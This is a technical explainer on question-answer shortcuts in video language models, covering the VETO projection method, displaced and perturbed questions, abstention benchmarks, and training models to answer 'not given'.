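An imbalance between modalities may accompany poor results without causing them. *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (2026) compares five ways of training an image captioning model and finds only a weak relation between balanced gradients and good captions. Five conditions are too few to distinguish anything but a nearly perfect relation from chance. Still, the method that reduced the imbalance most did best on one dataset but not on the other two, so balancing the gradients is not a reliable way to improve captions.

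### A shortcut from filtered data

Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether video language models learn a shortcut from questions that they can't already answer without seeing the video. They used Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. Each clip has a label such as "Covering [X]", with the object's name in place of [X]. They sorted 47 of these labels into 16 families whose members differ only in what happens over time, such as covering and uncovering. The correct option for each clip was its label, and the wrong options came from the same family where possible.

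They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B each question three times without the video, shuffling the options, and discarded the questions it answered correctly every time. This removed about 10% of the questions and left 56,922 for training. Finally, they fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on data for a particular task.

Training raised accuracy with the video from 49.1% to 89.6%, and text-only accuracy from 19.3% to 49.8%. Text-only accuracy was already far above chance after one pass through the data, and also when the training set had only 1,000 questions. It rose by at least 20 points in all seven video language models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. Filtering had removed the questions the original model could guess, but training taught it to guess the answers to some of those that remained.

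Shin and colleagues don't identify the pattern that the models learned. Reshuffling the options during training made almost no difference, so the pattern wasn't the position of the correct answer. It may come from how they built the options. Eight families had only two labels, so they padded the list to four with labels from similar families, and the added labels were never correct. A model that learned to rule them out could guess between the other two and be right half the time on these questions, which make up 43% of the test set. That alone would bring text-only accuracy to about 36%, against 25.7% for random guessing.

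Other patterns must account for the rest, and some of them may also hold outside the dataset. One family contrasts objects "falling like a rock" with objects "falling like a feather or paper", and the options name the object.

Shin and colleagues next used Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and freely written questions, which they filtered in the same way. Fine-tuning left accuracy with the video at 61.1% but raised text-only accuracy from 21.3% to 38.3%. The gap between the two, the video-dependence gain, therefore fell from 39.8 to 22.8 points, whereas on Something-Something it had grown from 29.8 to 39.8. They conclude that the model uses the shortcut alongside the video on familiar data, but partly in place of it on unfamiliar data.

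The 17-point rise in text-only accuracy on Perception Test overstates the shortcut. The original model scored below chance without the video because the filter had removed many of the questions it guessed correctly. The questions have three options, so any other model would score 33.3% by guessing at random. Replacing the original model's guesses with random ones would have raised accuracy by 12 points, so only 5 points of the rise are above chance. On Something-Something, the fine-tuned model scored 24 points above chance without the video, which is clear evidence of the shortcut.

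The model's confidence is better evidence that something carried over. Shin and colleagues measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options, from 0% (certain of one option) to 100% (all options equally likely). On Perception Test without the video, this measure was about 82% for the original model and 33% for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had made the model much more confident in its answers without the video, although they were right only slightly more often than chance.

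### Keeping weight updates away from the text

Their remedy, VETO, restricts which changes fine-tuning can make to the model. It needs no description of the shortcut. Before training, the experimenters run the original model on 400 questions and their options, without videos or correct answers. At each weight matrix they are going to adapt, they record the vectors that come in. Stacking these $n$ vectors as the columns of a matrix $H$, they compute

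$$M = \frac{1}{n} H H^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which text-only input is most active. The method keeps just enough of them to account for 95% of the total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B this takes about 250 directions on average, or 7% of the available dimensions. With these directions as the columns of $U$, the projection

$$P = I - U U^{\top}$$

removes the part of any vector that lies along them. If fine-tuning would change the weights $W$ by $\Delta W$, VETO applies $\Delta W P$ instead. For every text direction $u$ in the span of $U$, $Pu = 0$, so

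$$(W + \Delta W P)\,u = W u$$

The layer therefore responds to $u$ exactly as it did before training.

For example, a layer might have two inputs, only the first of which is activated by text alone. If training would change their weights by 3 and 2, the projection makes the changes 0 and 2 instead. A text-only input of $(1, 0)$ then produces the same output as before, while an input of $(1, 1)$, with the video present, produces an output 2 higher. Fine-tuning can still change the model's answer, but only through activity that the text-only questions did not produce.

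Real models don't separate text and video so neatly, because the two mix as they pass through the layers. With the text alone, 95% of the activity at the text positions lies in the blocked directions, by design. When the video is added, this falls to 88%, because information from the frames moves some of the activity into directions that the updates can use.

Shin and colleagues apply the projection after every training step through LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. One pass through the data takes 6% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. On all seven models, VETO kept nearly all of the accuracy gain on Something-Something while suppressing much of the rise in text-only accuracy. The researchers tested transfer to six other benchmarks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows the model's accuracy with the video and, in the last two columns, how many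 percentage points its text-only accuracy rose above the original model's.

| Benchmark | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | VETO | Text-only rise, ordinary | Text-only rise, VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 49.1 | 89.6 | 89.2 | 30.5 | 6.0 |
| Perception Test | 61.1 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 17.0 | 4.9 |
| Vinoground | 55.9 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 13.5 | 7.7 |
| AoTBench | 41.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
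| MVBench | 58.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| TVBench | 42.4 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| TempCompass | 64.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

VETO beat ordinary fine-tuning on all six unfamiliar benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning still improved on the original model on four of the six, so Perception Test, where it gained nothing, is one of its less favorable cases. The filter doesn't explain VETO's lead, because it removed questions that the original model had guessed correctly. This lowered the original model's scores and put any model that stayed close to it, as VETO does, at a disadvantage.

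The choice of directions matters, since blocking the same number of random directions left text-only accuracy on Something-Something at 49.6%, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The timing also matters. The shortcut came back after a single projection at the start of training. A single projection at the end removed the shortcut but cut accuracy to 82.4%, because by then the model had stored useful information along those directions.

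It is less certain that VETO does better on new benchmarks because it removes the shortcut. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that the projection blocks every new use of text along the chosen directions, including valid ones. The projection may also keep fine-tuning from damaging how the original model processes questions. That would help on freely written questions even if the shortcut were harmless, and the comparison with random directions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

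### When is a prior rational?

Shin and colleagues accept that a good answerer should use its expectations as well as the video. In the worked example, "crying" was the best answer whenever the signal was weak. In their view, whether relying on expectations is a problem depends on what the model has learned to expect and whether the video still affects its decision.

Bayes' rule in terms of odds keeps these apart:

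$$\log\frac{p(\text{laughing}\mid \text{signal})}{p(\text{crying}\mid \text{signal})} = \log\frac{0.3}{0.7} + \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, −0.85. The second is the evidence from a "laughing" signal, which is 0.41 when $r$ is 60% and 2.20 when it is 90%. The prior shifts the total by a fixed amount without changing the evidence term. Using it is rational when the training proportions also hold where the model will be used. If they don't, the first term is wrong, but strong evidence can still outweigh it. Learning the prior reduces the model's use of the video only if it makes the second term smaller than it would otherwise have been.

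Something-Something shows no sign of displacement. When Shin and colleagues blocked the text positions from attending to the video, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 49.5%, so it was using the video heavily. On Perception Test, the evidence suggests displacement because the model was already confident before it had any frames, but its starting accuracy was below chance, which makes the extent hard to judge.

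A prior could also do harm by keeping $r$ low. Relying on "crying" is sensible for a model whose signal is right 60% of the time, but that reliance may have kept the signal from improving to 90%. The work on learning speeds suggests this, and if so, blocking the shortcut should raise accuracy even on familiar data.

In the experiments by Shin and colleagues, VETO scored about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, with 89.2% against 89.6% on Something-Something. When they repeated the comparison by training on NExT-QA, the scores were 71.6% and 71.7%, and on STAR, a set of questions about everyday activities, they were 70.9% and 70.5%. All these models could already match words to frames fairly well before fine-tuning. Easy guesses may do more harm to a model that still has to learn this from the VideoQA data.

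## What do displaced and perturbed questions reveal?

Withholding the video shows what a model can guess from the text, but not whether it still relies on the text when it is given frames. Pairing a question with a video it does not fit can test this. If a model answers "crying" to the baby question when the video shows an empty street, the answer must have come from the question and what the model has learned to expect of such questions.

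The inference is harder when the question almost fits the video. If the video shows a baby crawling across a rug, and someone changes "baby" to "dog" in the question, the model could respond in several ways.

| Response to "What is the dog doing?" | Likely source | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "Not given", or "There is no dog" | A comparison of question and video | The model noticed the mismatch, unless it declines fitting questions just as often |
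| "Barking" | The wording of the question | The model guessed from text, as a shortcut would lead it to |
| "Crawling" | The video | The model used the video but overlooked the word "dog" |
| "Cooking" | Unclear | The model misread the video or guessed at random |

Only "barking" points to a question-answer shortcut. "Crawling" is also wrong, but a model that ignored the frames would be unlikely to produce it for a dog. The fault behind "crawling" is poor video-text alignment, because the model recognized the movement without checking who was moving. Counting only how often a model fails to decline doesn't distinguish these two faults. Neither does a multiple-choice test with no option to decline, because the model has to pick something.

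### How Li and colleagues change the questions

Li and colleagues create mismatched pairs by displacement and perturbation. The pairs are mainly for training, but they can also serve as a test.

Displacement replaces a video's question with one written for another video. The mismatch is usually obvious, so a rough understanding of the video and the question is enough to notice it. But a general question like "What is the man doing?" fits any video with a man in it. Li and colleagues exclude such questions from displacement using a program that scans for that sentence pattern. The program would also exclude "What is the baby doing?", which has the same pattern.

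Perturbation changes only the one or few crucial words that a viewer needs to find the right part of the video. These include the subject, adjectives such as "white" or "left", and prepositions such as "above" or "before". The crucial words are easy to locate in TGIF-Action and TGIF-Transition because the templates Jang and colleagues used always put them in the same places. Li and colleagues replace them with different common words from the dataset.

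For free-form questions, Li and colleagues use Polyjuice, a text generator based on GPT-2. Its developers fine-tuned it on pairs of original and edited sentences, as *AutoCAD* (2022) describes, so that a control code selects the kind of edit. Li and colleagues use three codes: "lexical" changes one word and keeps its part of speech, "shuffle" moves or swaps the key entities, and "quantifier" changes a number.

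In the examples below, the word swaps in the template questions come from Li and colleagues. The Polyjuice rows illustrate what each code does.

| Intervention | Original question | Intervened question |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | What does the man do 3 times? | What does the girl in red do before closing her eyes? |
| Perturbed subject | What does the boy do 2 times? | What does the woman do 2 times? |
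| Perturbed adjective | What does the girl in red do 2 times? | What does the girl in black do 2 times? |
| Perturbed count | What does the boy do 2 times? | What does the boy do 5 times? |
| Perturbed order | What does the girl do before closing her eyes? | What does the girl do after closing her eyes? |
| Polyjuice, lexical | What is the woman slicing? | What is the woman washing? |
| Polyjuice, shuffle | Why did the boy look at the girl? | Why did the girl look at the boy? |
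| Polyjuice, quantifier | What are the two men carrying? | What are the three men carrying? |

Some edits change a word and leave the meaning alone, as when "child" becomes "kid". The original answer is then still correct, and "not given" would be a mistake. To catch these cases, Li and colleagues measure how far apart the two questions are with *Sentence-BERT* (2019), a network that turns each sentence into a vector. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors $u$ and $v$ that point in similar directions, which their cosine measures:

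$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

One minus this value can serve as a distance. If the distance between the original and the perturbed question exceeds a threshold, the correct response becomes "unknown". If it is below the threshold, the original answer remains correct, and the model gets an extra training example in slightly different words.

The threshold works only if changes of meaning produce larger distances than paraphrases do, and they may not. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) compared sentences with paraphrases and with versions in which an antonym replaced a word. The encoders tended to place the antonym version closer to the original than the paraphrase. If swapping "before" and "after" has the same effect, a perturbed question could keep an answer that is no longer correct.

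Results with other encoders are more favorable. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023), which uses pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, found that some encoders do react to antonyms, and it traced differences in how encoders handle negation to their fine-tuning data. The paraphrases Li and colleagues have in mind are also single-word swaps, which should be easier to recognize than a full rewording. The threshold therefore probably sorts many cases correctly, but its error rate is unknown.

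### When the changed question still has an answer

Even a perfect measure of the distance between two questions would not show whether the new one can be answered from the video. Changing "the man in red" to "the man in black" clearly changes a question's meaning, but if a man in black is standing next to the man in red, the new question still has an answer. If the test's answer key lists "not given", it will mark the correct answer wrong and reward a false refusal.

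Li and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but reply that such cases almost never occur in their datasets. They point out that when a video shows several people, the question usually has an adjective that singles one out. If "the man in red" becomes "the woman in red", there is usually no such woman, so the question no longer applies.

This reply works well for changes of subject but backfires for changes of adjective. The question includes "in red" because there are other people in the video, and one of them may be in black. Swapping "before" and "after" is also risky, since a clip that shows what the girl does before closing her eyes may well also show what she does after. Changing the count seems safest, because a boy who jumps twice in a three-second GIF probably does nothing else exactly five times.

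The reply also depends on the questions being regular. Li and colleagues describe their datasets as template-based, which lets a program find and exclude the general questions. Yet they also need Polyjuice, because some of the questions are free-form. Only TGIF-Action and TGIF-Transition, two of their six main datasets, use fixed templates. People wrote the questions in NExT-QA, and a question such as "Why is the man smiling?" would pass the filter while fitting every video with a smiling man. Polyjuice edits the question without any access to the video. *AutoCAD* notes that people still have to label Polyjuice's output, because Polyjuice isn't designed to produce any particular label. Li and colleagues instead rely on the distance threshold, which can't detect a second man in the video.

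In *Question Relevance in VQA*, Ray, Christie and colleagues (2016) measured how often natural questions fail to apply when moved to a different still image. They paired 1,500 images with random questions from a dataset in which people had written each question for a particular image. Three workers judged whether each question applied to its new image, and the majority decided. In 79% of the 10,793 pairs, the question did not apply. It still made sense in the other 21%, so labeling every displaced question inapplicable, without a filter, would have been wrong about one time in five.

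To see what this does to a test, let $v$ be the share of intervened questions that still have an answer. If a model declines a share $r_m$ of the true mismatches and a share $r_a$ of the questions that still have an answer, its overall rate of declining is

$$D = (1 - v)\,r_m + v\,r_a$$

A perfect model has $r_m = 1$ and $r_a = 0$, so it declines $1 - v$ of the questions, which is 79% when $v$ is 21%. A model that declines every question scores 100%, so it looks better than the perfect model.

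It is hard to say how the 21% carries over to video. Questions about videos often mention a specific event, which makes an accidental fit less likely, but a long video also shows more things for a question to fit. The style of the questions probably matters most. Accidental fits are plausibly rare for templates that name a person, an action and a count, but researchers should check a sample of freely written questions by hand before assuming the same of them.

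### Mismatched questions about images

Ray and colleagues wanted systems that notice when a question is irrelevant to an image. At the time, systems for answering questions about images always gave an answer. In one of their examples, a system answers "What is the capital of Argentina?" with "fire hydrant", which can hardly have come from the question's wording.

Ray and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when a question doesn't fit the image, using the entropy of a model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers. The classifier reached 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%, and 64.2% when given all the answer probabilities. Ignoring the model's confidence and comparing the question with an automatically generated caption of the image worked better, at 74.5%. Low confidence was therefore a poor sign of mismatch, at least in models of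 that period.

People also compared a system that flagged questions as irrelevant with one that always answered. They preferred the flagging system in 65.8% of cases and the other in 1.6%. But more than four fifths of the 120 questions were irrelevant, which favored the system that flagged them.

*Question Relevance in Visual Question Answering* (2018) built its mismatched pairs in the same way, from questions that people had written for other images. This is displacement, though the paper doesn't use that term, and Li and colleagues applied it to video years later.

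Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a more careful version in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. They started from MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark about images, and removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer from the text alone. Such questions can still be answered when the image is wrong. Next they dropped questions that would suit most images, such as one asking for the correct caption. They then shuffled the remaining images and questions and checked every pair by hand. This left 356 questions, compared with 919 in a companion test that mismatches the answer options instead of the image, so clean mismatches are evidently hard to make.

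Miyai and colleagues also prevent a model from scoring well by declining everything. Their main score, dual accuracy, counts a success only if the model answers a question correctly when shown the right image and declines it when shown the wrong one. The table gives dual accuracy for some of the models they tested. The middle column is for prompts that do not mention declining, and the last column is for prompts where one of the listed options states that the image and question are unrelated.

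| Model | Accuracy with the right image | Dual accuracy, no hint | Dual accuracy, option to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 84.8% | 2.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 80.1% | 37.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.3% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| InternVL2-40B | 90.7% | 42.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 65.2% | 69.4% |

Without a hint, models that answered fitting questions well were hardly more likely to notice mismatches (the correlation across models was 0.07). LLaVA-OneVision-7B nearly always answered mismatched questions, but adding an option to decline raised its dual accuracy from 2.5% to 50.6%. Much of the failure in the middle column therefore comes from models not treating refusal as a permitted reply, and is weak evidence of whether they can detect the mismatch.

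The size of the mismatch also matters. With no hint, GPT-4o declined 90.2% of the questions with a wrong image, but 52.3% when the image matched the question and only the correct option was missing. A model has to compare the remaining options closely with the image to detect that the correct one is missing, much as it has to compare single words with the video to detect a perturbed question.

### Swapping the video instead of the question

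Given two matched pairs of video and question, $(V_1, Q_1)$ and $(V_2, Q_2)$, displacement replaces $Q_1$ with $Q_2$ in the first pair, while a video swap replaces $V_2$ with $V_1$ in the second. Both produce the mismatched pair $(V_1, Q_2)$, but they allow different comparisons. After a video swap, one can check whether the model gives the same answer to $Q_2$ as it did with $V_2$.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, ran this test on current video language models as part of the ClueProbe benchmark. They took 200 questions that could be answered from a video and changed one thing at a time. In some cases they replaced the video with ten seconds of black or an unrelated clip. In others they kept the video and changed the question, either by suggesting a wrong answer ("Is it an accordion?") or by presupposing an event that never happened. They chose half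 of the questions from those that most models had answered wrongly in a pilot run, so the set is harder than an ordinary sample.

The unrelated clip always came from a different collection and showed a different kind of scene. One collection has third-person recordings of household activities, and the other has first-person recordings from head-mounted cameras. The mismatch is therefore more obvious than in Li and colleagues' pairs, which take the replacement question from the same dataset. Three of the 200 questions had no swapped version because they could be answered from any video.

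Each model answered under two prompts. The first asked for a brief, direct answer based only on the video. The second also allowed an uncertain guess or the reply that the video does not settle the question. Each cell below shows the percentage for the first prompt, then the percentage for the second.

| Model | Declined, blank video | Declined, swapped video | Accepted a wrong suggestion | Accepted a false premise |
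|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 73.0 / 100 | 58.9 / 95.9 | 2.0 / 1.5 | 46.7 / 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.0 / 98.0 | 66.8 / 95.4 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 40.7 / 13.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0 / 55.1 | 0.5 / 30.6 | 31.0 / 39.5 | 37.5 / 71.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.5 / 99.5 | 20.3 / 95.9 | 5.5 / 30.5 | 19.1 / 26.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.0 / 85.4 | 0.0 / 88.8 | 29.6 / 38.5 | 31.0 / 29.1 |

Under the plain prompt, two of the three open models answered nearly every question when shown a black screen or an unrelated clip. Even GPT-6.1 Terra answered about four in ten questions when shown the wrong video. When the prompt allowed declining, every model except Qwen3-VL-2B declined at least 85% of the time in both conditions. These models can detect such gross mismatches, but they often answer anyway unless told they may decline.

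One question asks what type of instrument the person wearing the camera is playing. Under the plain prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B gives the correct answer, "guitar", whether the video is present, removed, blank or swapped. Guitar is a sensible guess, and by the logic of the test, at least three of the four answers came from the text.

The fourth answer, given with the video present, seems to be based on the video. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues asked whether the instrument was an accordion, the model said no, and when they suggested a guitar, it agreed. Under the prompt that allows declining, it answered "guitar" with the right video and declined in the other three conditions. When no video fits the question, the model seems to fall back on the most likely instrument. An unchanged answer therefore shows only that the text was enough to produce it.

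The results with suggested answers support this reading across the whole set. With the video, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 94.5% of correct suggestions and 5.5% of wrong ones, a gap of 89 points. Without the video, it accepted 50.0% of correct suggestions and 39.5% of wrong ones, a gap of 10.5 points. For VideoLLaMA3-7B, the gap shrank from 67.4 to 8.5 points, even though this model had never declined to answer when the video was blank or swapped under the plain prompt. So a model's tendency to answer mismatched questions is a poor measure of how much it relies on the text when the question fits the video.

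The open models adopted wrong suggestions more often when the video contained nothing to check them against. Under the plain prompt, on another 100 questions that the video does not answer, Qwen3-VL-2B adopted a wrong suggestion 73.0% of the time, VideoLLaMA3-7B 70.7%, Qwen3-VL-8B 19.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 11.0% and GPT-6.1 Terra 6.1%.

False-premise questions are the closest ClueProbe comes to perturbation, because most of the question still fits the video. One version of the instrument question asks what the person keeps playing after the lamp next to the sofa suddenly goes out, which never happens. Qwen3-VL-8B answers "guitar" under both prompts, which is true of the video but doesn't challenge the premise. This response belongs in the "crawling" row of the table of responses. It is an oversight in matching the words to the frames and does not necessarily involve a shortcut.

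Here the leading models had no advantage under the plain prompt. GPT-6.1 Terra accepted 46.7% of the false premises, more than any open model, and allowing it to decline hardly changed that rate. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted the fewest, 19.1%, but it declined none of these questions under the plain prompt. Its remaining responses either corrected the premise or gave an answer that didn't clearly accept it. The prompt that allows declining raised Qwen3-VL-2B's acceptance rate from 37.5% to 71.0%.

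A video from the wrong collection is also easier to detect than a missing answer in a video of the right scene. Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 58.9% of the questions with swapped videos, but only 40.0% of those where the video showed the right scene without the answer. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates were 66.8% and 27.0%.

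## How are models trained to answer "not given"?

Admitting-ignorance training alters some of the questions in an ordinary VideoQA training set and makes "not given" or "unknown" the correct response to them. The encoders and the interaction module stay as they were. Li and colleagues give pseudo-code for the open-ended format, and the multiple-choice version follows the same steps with a different target and loss:

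1. The program draws a training example, consisting of a video $V$, a question $Q$ and the correct answer $a^*$.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below $p(e)$, the intervention probability for the current epoch (one pass through the training data), it displaces or perturbs the question, which becomes $Q'$.
3. It sets the target. An unaltered question keeps $a^*$. An altered one gets "not given", unless the change left the meaning nearly intact.
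4. The model receives the video and the question and outputs its probabilities.
5. The program computes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and moves the weights $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers it, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate.

### The option sets

In the multiple-choice format, every training question gets "not given" as an extra option, whether or not the program alters the question. If only the altered questions had it, the model could simply pick it whenever it appeared. An unaltered question with $N$ options therefore has the set

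$$\mathcal{A}' = \{a_1, \dots, a_N, \text{"not given"}\}$$

For an altered question, the program throws out the $N-1$ wrong options and draws replacements $b_1, \dots, b_{N-1}$ at random from all the options in the training set. It keeps the answer to the original question as a lure:

$$\mathcal{A}'' = \{b_1, \dots, b_{N-1}, a^*, \text{"not given"}\}$$

If it started with five options, the baby example might look like this. The random options are made up to resemble those in a dataset with many kinds of questions.

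| | Unaltered question | Altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the baby doing? | What is the dog doing? |
| Options | crying, crawling, sleeping, eating, waving, not given | on the table, pouring water, three, to reach the ball, crawling, not given |
| Correct option | crawling | not given |

Li and colleagues replace the wrong options because one of them might answer the new question. Suppose the original question asks what a girl does before closing her eyes, and one wrong option is what she does afterward. If the program changes "before" to "after", that option becomes correct, so "not given" would be the wrong answer. Replacements from a large, varied pool are much less likely to be correct by chance.

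To confuse the model, they keep the lure, an answer that was correct for this video until the question changed. The model has to learn not to pick it out of habit. Without the lure, the model could rule out five unfamiliar options and choose "not given" by elimination. Replacing the lure with another random option lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

Suppose the model recognizes the crawling but overlooks the word "dog", and scores the lure, "crawling", at 2 and the other five options at 0. Softmax gives "crawling" a probability of 0.60 and each of the others 0.08, so the loss on "not given" is 2.52. The gradient pushes the score of "not given" up with a strength of 0.92 and pushes the other scores down by the same total, with 0.60 on "crawling" and 0.32 spread over the four random options. Most of the correction therefore targets the model's failure to match the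 question's subject to the video.

The lure works differently for a displaced question. If the new question is "What does the girl in red do before closing her eyes?", a model that guesses from the wording might favor "smile". But the options are random except for "crawling", so "smile" is probably not among them, and the loss can't penalize a guess the model can't make. It can only penalize choosing "crawling", which would mean describing the video regardless of the question. So in multiple choice, mainly the perturbed questions act directly against question-answer shortcuts, because the lure still sounds like a natural answer to them.

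Models can also choose an extra option for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested language models on reasoning problems with the options "True", "False" and "Unknown". The models often chose "Unknown" when they already had enough evidence to answer. They kept choosing that option when it was renamed "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the rate changed by at most 6.2 points. In admitting-ignorance training, the unaltered questions counter this tendency because they include "not given" as a wrong answer.

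### An extra output for open-ended questions

Open-ended questions in these datasets have a fixed pool of $C$ answers. Li and colleagues reject adding "unknown" as answer number $C+1$ because the new class could dominate the others. Judging by the success rate of random guessing, the pool in TGIF-QA has about 1,700 answers. If 30% of the training questions had the answer "unknown", that class would be about 700 times as common as the average real answer. A model could then lower its loss considerably by favoring "unknown" on every question.

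They give the model a separate output instead. The last layer now produces $C+1$ numbers, $h_1$ to $h_{C+1}$. Softmax turns the first $C$ into probabilities for the answers, as before. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns the last into the probability that the model is ignorant:

$$p_{\text{ign}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h_{C+1}}}$$

Because $p_{\text{ign}}$ is outside the softmax, raising it does not take probability away from the answers. When discussing their results, Li and colleagues say the method simply adds an "unknown" class to the answer set, but this better describes the option they rejected.

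The loss combines both outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-d)\log p_{a^*} - \big(d\log p_{\text{ign}} + (1-d)\log(1-p_{\text{ign}})\big)$$

Here $d$ is the semantic distance between the original question and the one the model received, on a scale from 0 (the program did not change the question) to 1. The part before the brackets is the usual loss on the correct answer, scaled down as $d$ increases. The bracketed part trains the ignorance output and is smallest when $p_{\text{ign}} = d$. This makes $d$ a soft label, a target that can lie anywhere between "knows" and "does not know".

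Suppose the model gives the original answer a probability of 0.6 and puts its own ignorance at 0.3.

| Distance $d$ | Loss from the answer | Loss from the ignorance output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (question unaltered) | 0.511 | 0.357 | 0.868 |
| 0.8 | 0.102 | 1.035 | 1.137 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.204 | 1.204 |

At $d = 0$, the update raises the probability of the answer and lowers $p_{\text{ign}}$. At $d = 0.8$, it raises $p_{\text{ign}}$ toward 0.8 but still pushes weakly toward the original answer. At $d = 1$, only $p_{\text{ign}}$ matters.

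The soft label makes sense for near-paraphrases, such as "kid" for "child", but whether a question fits a video is not a matter of degree in the same way. Changing "What is the woman slicing?" to "What is the woman washing?" might produce a distance of 0.4, and the loss would then reward the old answer with a weight of 0.6, even though the woman isn't washing anything. In multiple choice, a threshold on the distance decides whether the old answer still counts as correct. The open-ended loss instead gives the old answer partial credit, which increases as the distance between the questions shrinks, even when their answers differ.

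When $d = 1$, the loss does not depend on the answer probabilities. A model can give "crying" a probability of 0.9 for a video of an empty street and incur almost no loss, provided that $p_{\text{ign}}$ is close to 1. If displaced questions do weaken the shortcut in this format, they must do so indirectly, by changing the layers that the two outputs share. Those layers have to represent whether the question fits the video in order to raise $p_{\text{ign}}$ for the right pairs, and this may also improve the answer scores.

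### Fewer altered questions as training goes on

The share of altered questions falls from epoch to epoch according to

$$p(e) = \frac{p_r\,(e-E)^2}{E^2}$$

where $e$ is the current epoch, $E$ is the total number of epochs and $p_r$ sets the starting level. Li and colleagues choose $p_r$ separately for each dataset by accuracy on validation data, and suggest 0.3 as a starting point, with equal numbers of displaced and perturbed questions. For $E = 10$ and $p_r = 0.3$, the first epoch has $0.3 \times 81/100 = 0.243$, or 24.3%. The full schedule is:

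| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered questions (%) | 24.3 | 19.2 | 14.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

The average is 8.6%, and nearly nine tenths of the alterations fall in the first half of training.

Li and colleagues present this as curriculum learning, which means ordering training material from easy to hard. It is easy to notice that a displaced question has nothing to do with the video, harder to notice the one changed word in a perturbed question, and hardest to answer the original question. The schedule follows this order only loosely, because three quarters of the questions are unaltered even in the first epoch, and the formula changes the total share of altered questions without moving from displaced questions to perturbed ones.

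Their more practical reason is that, in earlier experiments, models trained with a fixed share tended to answer "not given" to difficult test questions that did have an answer, which lowered accuracy.

Bayes' rule shows why this could happen. Suppose a model can't match the question to the video for 90% of altered questions and 20% of unaltered ones. If a quarter of the training questions are altered, the probability that a question it can't match is an altered one is

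$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.2} = 0.60$$

Declining is then the best response to any question the model finds hard. When 7.5% of questions are altered, as in epoch 5, the same calculation gives 0.27. If the model can guess right on half of the unaltered questions it finds hard, answering succeeds 37% of the time and declining 27%, so it should answer. The last epoch has no altered questions, like an ordinary test set.

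This explanation assumes that the model can decline to answer during the test. Li and colleagues say they leave the test data unchanged, which would mean that multiple-choice questions have no "not given" option. Their other explanation, that a fixed share may leave the model with too little practice on the original questions, does not require this assumption.

Developers who want a finished model to decline face a similar trade-off, but they look for a good constant share of unanswerable training examples. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), which describes a text-only question answering system for banking, tried shares from 10% to 30% and found the best balance at 22%. The model gave plausible answers that its documents didn't support when the share was too low, and declined questions that the documents did answer when it was too high. For questions about images, Miyai and colleagues settled on 40%, split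 evenly between questions with the wrong image and questions with the correct option missing. A larger share improved detection of unsolvable questions but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones.

In the last epoch of Li and colleagues' training schedule, "not given" is still an option for every question but is never correct, so this epoch trains the model not to choose it. After training, their models still decline to answer many altered questions.

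The method adds almost nothing to training time or memory, because it replaces original questions with altered ones. Training on both versions of every example would take much more. Multiple choice does require the model to score one more option per question. The model also trains on the original questions slightly less often. With the schedule above, it trains on each one about 9.1 times in ten epochs instead of ten.

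### Can a model learn "not given" from the text alone?

The altered questions are supposed to force the model to compare the question with the video, but the multiple-choice options may make that comparison unnecessary. People or templates produced the original options to suit their question. An altered question comes with random options, and if the question is displaced, the lure also belongs to a different question. "On the table", "three" and "crawling" are poor answers to a question about why a man is smiling, whatever the video shows. A model could learn to choose "not given" whenever no other option suits the question, which would replace one text shortcut with another.

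In Li and colleagues' formulation, the model scores each option separately, so it can't compare the options to detect that they are a jumble. But it could still choose "not given" without using the video when no option suits the question, by giving a score of 3 to any option that suits the question, −3 to any that doesn't, and 0 to "not given".

| Type of question | Options that suit it | Probability of "not given" | Loss |
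|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | All five | 0.01 | 1.62 |
| Displaced | None | 0.80 | 0.22 |
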